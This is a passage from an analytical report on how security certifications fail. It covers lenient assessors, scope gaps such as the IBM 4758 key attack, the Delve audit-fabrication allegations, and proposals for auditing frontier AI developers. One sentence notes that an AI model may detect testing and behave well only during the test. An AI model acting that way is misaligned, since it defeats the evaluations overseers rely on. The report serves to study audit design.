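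The evaluation offers even less support for Clark's second claim, that organisations requiring suppliers to certify have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

A better test would follow the same firms before and after certification. The evaluators considered this but chose to compare two groups because it was faster. The insurer could also compare firms by their reason for certifying, which applicants already give. Firms that certified only because a contract required it are probably more like ordinary firms than those that volunteered. If their claims fell as much as the volunteers' did, selection would be a less convincing explanation for the drop.

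### Evidence from American hospitals

Researchers have been able to compare breaches with the technology in use at American hospitals, because hospitals must disclose breaches by law and an industry database lists the technology each hospital uses. Their studies test whether security spending works better when it is voluntary, and whether it works at all when it is only for show. They don't test Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001 specifically.

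Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security spending that hospitals made in advance with spending that followed a breach. Their data covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Owen Graduate School of Management's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* They estimated each hospital's spending from its size, its security products and the typical prices of those products. They then used a statistical model to estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a hospital suffers a breach at a given moment if it hasn't had one yet.

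Each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower hazard. For reactive spending, the reduction was 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where hospitals were under legal pressure, the reduction for proactive spending shrank to about 1% per unit. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones.

In the same model, legal pressure was associated with a 79% lower hazard for a hospital with no security spending, though this advantage shrank as spending rose. The model therefore doesn't show that voluntary schemes work better than legal requirements. Perhaps the law pushed hospitals to fix the most obvious problems, leaving less for further spending to fix. The estimate of how much the law weakens the effect of proactive spending is also uncertain, as it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

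Selection is a problem here too. In another version of the model, hospitals under no legal pressure that invested proactively had a 94% lower hazard than reactive ones with the same total spending. The timing of purchases alone seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, and proactive hospitals were probably better run in other ways. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

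An earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), looked at compliance rather than spending. It analysed 243 hospitals and allowed for the possibility that breaches and how compliant a hospital believed itself to be could affect each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, a breach reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. Hospitals that already run their security well may gain little from meeting a rule.

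The largest study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), is about symbolic adoption, which means adopting a practice on paper without changing what the organisation does. It followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them to 938 breaches. It measured security investment by counting how many technologies each hospital had from a fixed list that included firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

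Angst and colleagues expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. Each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period. They suggest that hackers may target hospitals that advertise their security or have more to steal. Larger hospitals also probably own more security products and hold more records, and this part of the analysis did not adjust for size.

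The researchers then used a growth mixture model, which sorts organisations into hidden groups according to how their outcomes change over time. They found two groups. In the first, each additional technology was associated with a further 6% rise per year in the odds of a breach. In the second, there was no clear increase. Angst and colleagues call the first group symbolic adopters and the second substantive adopters, meaning hospitals that built security into their daily work. At an average level of security technology, the predicted chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive adopters in 2006, and 38 points higher by 2013.

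This is weaker evidence about symbolic adoption than it appears, because Angst and colleagues never observed whether staff used the technology. They inferred the groups from the hospitals' breach records, so we should expect one group to have more breaches. The symbolic group could also contain no more than about 5% of hospitals, because its members had at least a 38% chance of a breach and only about 2% of all hospitals recorded one in 2013.

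The independent evidence is about which hospitals fell into each group. Older, smaller, for-profit and religious hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, as were those in smaller chains and those slower to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it. Most of this matches the researchers' predictions from theory, though they had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters.

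The breach count poses another problem. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains share patient records. For 2005 to 2010 they counted 515 hospitals with a breach, while Kwon and Johnson counted 234 from the same databases. The yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37, which may reflect a few breaches at large chains. A few breaches could therefore have influenced which kinds of hospital looked symbolic.

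Together, the hospital studies are fairly good evidence that owning security products isn't enough. They are much less reliable on how many organisations adopt security for show, or how much harm this does.

### Lists of controls and management systems

The evidence is better for short lists of specific controls than for management-system standards. Cyber Essentials has a clear mechanism, since updated software no longer contains the flaws that common attack tools exploit. The insurance data also suggest a benefit, though they can't show its size. The main doubt is whether certified firms keep the controls running all year. Such and colleagues raise this themselves, and say that researchers still need to test how well the scheme's checks ensure compliance.

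No comparable test exists for ISO/IEC 27001, because each firm chooses its own controls and there is no fixed set to check against a list of vulnerabilities. The studies of certified firms described earlier measured profits and share prices, not breaches.

The limited evidence suggests that organisations can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without having every basic protection in place. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations that had the certificate but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them (about 22) said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 55%. Some may have had good reasons, such as dealing with the same risk in a different way, but few firms can safely do without protections this basic.

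Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when attackers stole the data of about 148 million people in 2017, according to Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev's *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*. The standard required the company to watch for new vulnerabilities and deal with them, but employees had failed to fix a known one. Subsidiaries had also relied on the certificate instead of doing proper security reviews. One breach isn't evidence of the standard's average effect, but it does show that a company can have an audited process for fixing vulnerabilities and still leave a serious one unfixed.

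Danylak and colleagues also ran an experiment on why staff might ignore certified procedures. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud company where a colleague had shared a password against the rules. Participants who saw a greater security threat felt more fear, which made them more willing to follow the rules. Those who saw a greater threat of losing customers were less willing. The researchers did not expect this second result, and it reflects only what people said they would do. If it holds up, staff may be less likely to follow the rules at firms that get certified mainly to please customers.

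The leading AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, look more like ISO/IEC 27001 than like Cyber Essentials. Judging by the security record, we should expect either AI standard to improve safety less than a short list of measures that outsiders could try to defeat. If developers with an AI certificate turn out to have fewer incidents, we will need to know how careful they were before they applied.

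## How do firms get certified without being secure?

A firm can hold a valid security certificate and still be easy to attack. It may have chosen an assessor who isn't thorough, had only some of its systems assessed, met the standard only around the time of the audit, or submitted false evidence. Fabricating evidence breaks any scheme's rules, but the other methods are often allowed because schemes leave those choices to the firm.

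### Choosing a lenient assessor

In most certification schemes, a firm chooses and pays its own assessor. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe how this works under Common Criteria and FIPS-140, two standards for evaluating equipment such as card terminals and smart cards. The vendor hires a commercial laboratory and has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. To guard against this, both schemes have a government body that reads the laboratory's report before granting the certificate and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

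The laboratory's decision resembles the firm's decision in the model set out earlier. Let F be the fees a laboratory would lose by failing a client, c the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and S the cost to the laboratory if that happens. Leniency pays when:

F > cS

If laboratories never lose their licences, cS is small, and even a modest F is enough to make leniency pay.

The Ingenico i3300, a card terminal on which shoppers typed their PINs, passed an evaluation of this kind. The standard required terminals to resist devices attached to capture PINs. Murdoch and colleagues report that an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room to hide the tapping device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published.

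A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade body, ran its own version of the scheme and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". Some vendors advertised them as certified anyway. The researchers asked for the report and the laboratory's name, both of which are public in a genuine Common Criteria evaluation. They got neither, and a laboratory that stays anonymous risks almost nothing by writing a bad report.

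The i3300 is only one product, and researchers may have picked it because it looked weak. A fairer way to grade assessors is to give them something with known flaws, as Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) did in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. PCI DSS requires many online merchants to have an approved company scan their websites for vulnerabilities. The researchers built a mock online shop with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off, and ran six scanners against it. None fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines, and a shop could get a certificate while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found at least one violation of the standard on 86% of them.

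Weak scanning software may explain these results better than the scanning companies' wish to please their customers. But merchants choose their scanning company, so a merchant that wants an easy pass can benefit from weak software too.

### When the least trustworthy firms want the certificate most

A certificate that is easy to get can also attract less trustworthy firms. The best evidence comes from TRUSTe, an American organisation that sold websites privacy seals to display for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

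Neither visitors nor TRUSTe could easily see how sites behaved, so Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. The systems entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings with the seal programmes' member lists for about half a million of the most popular websites.

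| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for popularity and for whether a site was a .com or a .org. Sites with downloads and sign-up forms can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simpler sites can, so he also compared sealed and unsealed sites within that group alone. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

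A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. His figures imply that 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones held the TRUSTe seal, so seeing it should have made a visitor more suspicious of the site.

This is adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy organisations are the keenest to get a certificate. Microsoft and eBay both displayed the seal, but visitors already trusted them, so the seal probably brought these companies few extra customers. A site with something to hide had more to gain. Maxmoolah, a TRUSTe member, offered "free" gifts to people who signed up, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week. In the earlier model, R was larger for dubious sites, and K was small for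 everyone because TRUSTe asked for little change.

By contrast, careful firms are probably more likely to apply for Cyber Essentials, because they can certify most cheaply. If a certificate requires few costly measures, careful firms lose that advantage, and the applicants are more likely to be firms that need help looking respectable.

Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a seal like this, and sites would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so later members still benefit from the early members' good reputation. If so, the membership should become less trustworthy over time. The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. (These figures are presumably lower than the 5.4% figure because they include members outside the most popular half-million sites.) Edelman had no ratings from earlier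 years, so he applied each site's current rating to the past. The trend therefore reflects which sites joined and left, not changes in how a site behaved.

BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory complaint record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. It also charged the firms it certified, at similar prices, so being paid by those firms doesn't explain its better results. The bureau may have had more reputation to lose, which would mean a larger S in the auditor's calculation.

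The evidence that the BBBOnline seal indicated trustworthiness is weak, though. A random group of 287 sites would contain about seven untrustworthy ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman even estimates that those with the seal were less trustworthy, though this could also be due to chance. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part.

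TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study when Edelman posted an early version. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change its policies or practices first. It also said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It said that two of the four dubious members Edelman had named had left the programme and that a third was on the member list because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software and would have to submit it to a new certification programme.

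Edelman wrote in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its seal for more than 13 months before it left, that some of the sites listed in error had stayed on the list for at least 17 months, and that Webhancer still had its seal.

TRUSTe's rejection rate shows that it did not certify everyone, but not whether the applicants it turned away were the dangerous ones. A better defence of TRUSTe is that it and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal information and had no rule against bundling spyware with downloads or sending hundreds of emails. A site could therefore keep every promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If both points are right, many of the untrustworthy members had not cheated,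 and the seal did not cover what visitors cared about.

### Leaving the weak part out

Banks had a similar problem with the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module for storing the encryption keys that protect payments. It achieved the highest level of FIPS-140 certification. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected the hardware. But the evaluation left out the IBM software that controlled what bank staff could do with the keys.

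The software was supposed to prevent any one person from learning a key. It used 112-bit keys, which are too long to guess, but for compatibility with older equipment it also allowed 56-bit keys, which a computer can find by trying every possibility. It refused to release a long key encrypted under a short one. However, each long key consisted of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not check that the halves belonged together. Murdoch and colleagues describe an attack that Bond, one of the three, had published in 2001:

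1. Have the module generate two short keys, and find their values by trying every possibility. This took two days in 2001.
2. Combine the two short keys into one long key, which the module accepts.
3. Ask the module to release its other long keys encrypted under the new one.
4. Decrypt them.

The attacker does not need to touch the mesh or the sensors. The certificate described the hardware accurately, but the banks needed the whole system to be secure.

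A firm that narrows the scope may not intend to deceive anyone. Certification is expensive, and assessing a small part of a system costs less than assessing all of it. This becomes a problem when other people rely on the certificate without knowing its limits. When customers dispute card payments, banks ask courts to treat certification as evidence that the system works, but they often do not disclose the assessment reports. The customer's expert then cannot find out what the assessors left out.

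### Passing on the day

Target, an American retailer, obtained its PCI DSS certification in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. That November, attackers began stealing card details from its tills, and eventually took about 40 million card numbers. Target may have let its controls lapse after the assessment, the assessor may have missed a flaw, or the standard may not have covered the attackers' route. Even a perfect assessment in September could not have shown whether customers' cards would be safe in November.

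As early as 1970, a task force chaired by Willis Ware recommended periodic recertification "as indicated by operational circumstances" in its advice to the US Defense Department on protecting classified information in shared computers. Certificates for card terminals do expire, but Murdoch and colleagues note that the manufacturer has probably stopped making the product by then. They suggest that a new criminal technique should also trigger a fresh assessment.

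Some certifiers rely on complaints to learn when a member has stopped meeting the standard. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003 and found that none had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. He also cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the expulsion of Gratis Internet, which sold its users' personal data. Complaints are a poor way to find hidden problems, because users who don't know that a company has sold their data have no reason to complain.

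An assessment of an AI model may go out of date faster than one of a card terminal because developers change models often. Also, a model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

### Fabricated evidence and the Delve case

False evidence is harder to document than the other methods, because everyone involved has a reason to hide it. Some American defence contractors have claimed security scores they had not earned. In 2026 a start-up called Delve, which sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, faced a much broader accusation of false evidence, which it denies.

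Delve and its accuser agree that someone outside the company copied a Delve spreadsheet with links to clients' draft audit reports, and that an anonymous email told hundreds of clients about the leak in December 2025. The following March, an employee of a former client, writing as DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of drafting auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's audit firms then signed the reports without checking them.

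DeepDelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 files and found the same sentence about endpoint security software in 493 of them. This count doesn't measure how similar the reports were overall. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Firms that buy the same software could also reasonably describe their controls in the same words.

Templates are a less convincing explanation for the sections that auditors are supposed to write. DeepDelver says that all 259 leaked type 2 reports, the fuller kind, had identical test procedures and results, with the same four controls that "could not be tested". The finding that no security incidents had occurred was missing the same word in every report. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

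If this is accurate, someone drafted the conclusions before doing the work. The drafts alone can't show whether auditors later tested the controls and changed the text, which matters a great deal, but DeepDelver says the auditors approved the same template.

DeepDelver also describes using the product. The software allegedly supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and Delve marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither. A public page listed security measures the firm did not have, including a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts). DeepDelver admits that the firm knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it did not have time to rewrite them.

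In this account, some of the firm's customers accepted its SOC 2 report without question. Others asked further questions, and the firm lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly. By asking to see the penetration test, a customer can raise q, the firm's chance of being caught, with very little effort.

DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used the same two audit firms, and that Delve presented these firms as American although they operated mainly from India. One of them, Accorp, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

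Delve says it is not an auditor. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement that Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes, adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, calls the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. He says the attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences to take the data.

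Kaushik also writes that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He says the company is removing audit firms that do not meet its standards, offering clients free re-audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He says it is also making clearer that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments are only starting points. He does not admit fabrication here, but his statements confirm that Delve maintained a network of auditors and supplied templates for board meetings, and they imply that its automation played some part in the audit process.

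Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that one of Delve's founders described the departure as "parting ways". Several clients announced they were moving to rival platforms.

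Delve had also handled the security certifications of Context AI, which later disclosed a security incident, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Companies can suffer incidents even after a sound audit, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the audits. In May 2026, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* still described the claims against Delve as allegations. Clients and investors can leave because they have lost confidence, so their departure doesn't prove that anyone fabricated evidence.

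Even if DeepDelver is wrong about the evidence, the business model has a problem. A software company that promises fast certification wants its clients to pass. If it also sends hundreds of them to a few auditors, an auditor that fails one client may lose the others. F is then the income from all the clients the company sends, rather than one client's fee.

### Changing who assigns, pays and checks the auditor

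False audit results are easier to prove when someone can repeat the measurement. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) did this with pollution audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors working under these rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

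The researchers ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, working with the state's environmental regulator. A randomly chosen group of plants got a new system with four changes:

- the auditor came by random assignment
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, which matters more than honest reporting alone.

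The auditor's condition, F > cS, helps to explain the result. With random assignment and central payment, auditors no longer lost business by reporting violations, so F fell close to zero. Repeat measurements raised c, and pay for accuracy raised S. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the same plants got all of them. We therefore shouldn't expect the same result from a scheme that makes only one change, such as having auditors disclose their fees.

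The trial also differed from voluntary schemes because the law required the plants to have an audit, and the regulator could punish those that polluted too much. A plant couldn't leave if it disliked its assigned auditor, but a firm in a voluntary scheme can leave or choose an easier certificate, and BBBOnline's small membership suggests that many will. Random assignment is therefore most likely to work where a law, or a customer too important to lose, keeps firms in the scheme.

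Another remedy is for the organisation that relies on the certificate to do the testing itself. The US National Security Agency originally evaluated computer products for handling classified information, and it had a strong incentive to find their flaws. FedRAMP's recent decision to assess cloud services itself partly returns to that approach. The drawback is that a government agency may not have enough experts to test every product.

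### Would the proposed audits of AI developers avoid these failures?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI audits. It proposes that independent organisations use confidential company information to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The contributors include staff of several organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, who know the practical problems but might gain work if the plan succeeds.

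Much of the proposal addresses the methods described above. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally, protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions, to prevent a developer from leaving out the weak part. To deal with developers that comply only on the day of the audit, each conclusion would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would continue between reviews. These rules are stricter than those of any security scheme covered so far.

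The proposal is less settled on how auditors should be paid. It would make auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, set cooling-off periods for people moving between the two, and standardise contracts so that companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent exploration of ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. As long as the developer pays, F remains large. It could be larger than in security, because there are few frontier developers and losing one as a client might cost a specialist auditor much of its income. Disclosing financial ties would let outsiders see this dependence without reducing it.

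A central fund like Gujarat's would fit this market fairly well. Developers could contribute in proportion to their size, and a separate body could choose the auditor. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations have the necessary skills and some of them also do other work for the same developers.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke accreditation, which would raise S. But the laboratories that test payment equipment can also lose their licences, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which one had. The new body would have to find poor audits and be willing to act on them. In Gujarat a technician could check an audit by measuring the same chimney again, but a second AI auditor might reasonably choose different tests and get different results, so a disagreement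 would not show that the first had been careless or dishonest. An overseer would get a clearer measure by hiding a known fault in a model, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their mock shop, and seeing which auditors found it.

The proposal would let auditors interview staff and see confidential information such as the inner workings of models, details of training, and records of how the company uses its computing power. At present, developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Auditors with better access would have caught many of the problems in this section. For example, an auditor who can interview staff may learn that a board meeting never happened, and one who can examine the whole system is less likely to certify the casing and overlook the software.

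Auditors' access would depend on which of four levels of audit they carried out. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, auditors could catch exaggeration, carelessness and gaps in coverage, but a determined developer could still deceive them with falsified evidence.

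Outsiders would also need to understand what an audit had covered. The proposal would let companies publish summaries or redacted reports, while boards and sometimes regulators saw the full version. That is reasonable, because a full report might help someone steal a model. But buyers of the IBM 4758 would have needed to know only that the evaluation had left out the software. The proposed reports would include the audit's scope and level of assurance, and companies should never be allowed to redact either.

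## When do buyers make a voluntary framework compulsory?

Large buyers tend to make a security framework compulsory when a supplier's weak security could harm them and most suppliers need their business. The British government, the US Defense Department and the card networks have all done this. Their demands brought in firms that would not otherwise have certified, but when nobody checked, many firms claimed to have done more than they had. A buyer can also back down when checking becomes expensive, as the Defense Department did.

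### What a contract changes

Suppose a firm would have to spend £25,000 a year on controls and £5,000 on an audit to earn a certificate honestly. The controls would save it £10,000 a year in losses. A customer then offers a contract worth £50,000 a year in profit, but only to certified suppliers. Using the formulas set out earlier, the firm's yearly payoffs are:

| Choice | Without the contract | With the contract |
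|---|---|---|
| Certify honestly | −£20,000 | £30,000 |
| Fake the certificate | −£5,000 minus expected penalty | £45,000 minus expected penalty |
| Don't certify | £0 | £0 |

The firm has no reason to certify without the contract. The contract makes honest certification well worth the money, but faking pays better unless the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of being caught) exceeds £15,000. If the only punishment is losing the £50,000, the chance of being caught would have to be above 30% to deter faking.

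Smaller contracts create a different problem because they may attract only firms that fake the certificate. If the contract were worth £15,000, an honest firm would lose £5,000 by certifying, so it would turn the contract down. A firm that faked the certificate would gain £10,000 minus the expected penalty. In this example, if nobody checks, any contract worth between £5,000 and £20,000 attracts only fakers. A buyer that demands the same certificate for every contract may therefore drive away honest suppliers and keep dishonest ones. An expected penalty of £15,000 would solve both problems.

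### Cyber Essentials in British government contracts

The British government began requiring Cyber Essentials in the year it launched the scheme. *Procurement Policy Note 09/14* made it mandatory for certain central government contracts advertised after 1 October 2014. The current rule, PPN 014, dates from February 2025, when the government updated the legal terms without changing the policy.

PPN 014 binds central departments, their agencies and other public bodies attached to them, and the NHS. Local councils and other public bodies can choose to follow it. It applies when a supplier will:

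- handle personal information about citizens
- handle personal information about government staff or ministers
- supply computer systems that store or process data classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest level
- deal with information about the day-to-day business of government

The rule covers a company that hires out cars to civil servants, because it holds their addresses and driving licence numbers, but not a sole trader who teaches ten people to drive. It forbids departments from requiring the certificate for every contract, partly to avoid deterring small firms and charities from bidding. This is sensible given the problem with small contracts described above.

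A supplier must normally show its certificate before the department awards the contract, and must renew it every year while the contract lasts. It can instead show that it has equivalent controls. Mccormack, who represents small firms' interests at the government's central buying agency, advises that a technically competent third party should verify those controls. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate isn't enough on its own because, according to PPN 014, firms don't usually include all five Cyber Essentials controls in its scope, and auditors are unlikely to test any of them.

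The government's own requirement has gaps too. A supplier can choose to certify only part of its business, so PPN 014 advises departments to check what the certificate covers. Departments can ask for Cyber Essentials Plus instead, but its price starts at about £1,400 plus tax, more than four times as much as the basic certificate.

Government contracts have brought firms into the scheme. In DSIT's impact evaluation, 35% of current and former certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. Certificate holders also reported that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the previous 12 months, public and private, required certification.

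In the application forms that CyberSmart tabulated, only 11.5% of applicants said they needed the certificate for a government contract, which suggests a smaller effect. One likely reason is that DSIT asked why firms had first certified, whereas applicants give a reason on the forms at every renewal. A firm may have first certified to win a government contract and later renewed because other customers liked the certificate. In both sources, most certificate holders had some other main reason.

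The requirement did not quickly make the scheme common, partly because most British firms never bid for the contracts it covers. Five years after the requirement took effect, certification bodies were still issuing only about 15,000 certificates a year.

Private buyers could extend the requirement to many more firms. DSIT found that 15% of Cyber Essentials certificate holders required their own suppliers to certify and another 33% were considering it. The NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, now urges large companies to require certification. Its *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook* says that to see significant improvement "you need to require it", and that promoting the scheme to a few suppliers will have limited impact.

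The playbook's main example is St James's Place, a wealth management company that told more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The company's head of cyber security reports that security incidents fell by about 80%. This is more informative than a comparison of volunteers with non-volunteers, because the partners did not choose to certify. But the company gives no incident counts or comparison group, and incidents may have fallen partly for other reasons. Cyber Essentials Plus also involves technical tests, so the result is weaker evidence about the basic certificate.

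The Ministry of Defence is trying something similar on a larger scale. In Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), its director of cyber defence says she has asked all industry partners to reach Level 0 of a new defence certificate by 31 December 2026. Level 0 is the lowest of four levels and includes Cyber Essentials for business-critical systems. The request is not a legal duty, but that will probably make little difference to a firm that depends on defence work.

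The higher levels are far more demanding. In Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), a security officer at Lockheed Martin, the first company to reach Level 3, says that level has over 300 requirements, each needing several pieces of evidence. The ministry wants main contractors to schedule any higher levels for their subcontractors after the December deadline, which should spread out the demand for assessors. The Pentagon faced a shortage of assessors when it tried to move its suppliers to outside certification.

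### American defence contractors

The Pentagon's contracts required contractors to follow the 110 requirements of NIST 800-171. At first, the Pentagon relied on the scores contractors reported after assessing themselves. A firm scores 110 if it meets every requirement and loses points for each one it misses, down to a minimum of −203.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019 and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. The problems included logins without a second factor, poor handling of known vulnerabilities and weak protection of sensitive information. The American health department, which had relied mainly on health care organisations' self-assessments, also found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing a sample.

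Some companies claimed far better security than they had. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it had hired told it the following year that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had brought under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Under the Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe up to three times the government's losses.

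A more recent case involved LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts. Government assessors scored it at −170. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance software company, records that LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over allegations that for almost four years it had failed to put required controls in place. Settlements like these resolve allegations without a court deciding whether they are true. They also come from cases the government chose to pursue, so they can't show how common false scores are.

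The settlements help show whether faking compliance pays. SBA (2026), the US government's small-business agency, estimates that compliance can cost a small contractor about $388,600 even when the contractor assesses itself. If a firm could save all of that by faking, and its only penalty were a settlement the size of LOGZONE's, complying would be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 77%. With a settlement the size of MORSECORP's, the threshold would be 8%. These calculations leave out the losses the controls would prevent, the costs a firm still has when it fakes, and the legal fees and possible loss of contracts if it is caught, so the true thresholds are probably lower. They could still be above the actual chance of getting caught, which nobody has published.

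The Pentagon set up CMMC in 2020 to check contractors' cybersecurity more reliably. Companies complained that the first version was too complicated, and the department simplified it in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, due a year later, would have required certification by an outside assessor for many new contracts involving sensitive information.

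There were too few assessors for the second phase. The number of authorised assessment firms rose only from 92 in December 2025 to 105 by June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov and PreVeil, a security vendor. The firms had issued 1,074 certificates at the main level by late March and about 1,600 by June. SBA says the second phase would have affected more than 120,000 small businesses, though some could have continued to assess themselves. Even if only a third had needed an outside assessor, certifying them all at the spring's pace would have taken about 18 years. More assessors would presumably have entered the market as demand grew, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan in case they didn't.

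The quality of the assessors was also in doubt. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its procedures for ensuring that assessment firms were eligible, as Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes. DoD OIG (2025) recommended that the accreditation body verify that certified assessors worked for the firms that listed them, and revoke the authorisation of any firm for which it could not do so.

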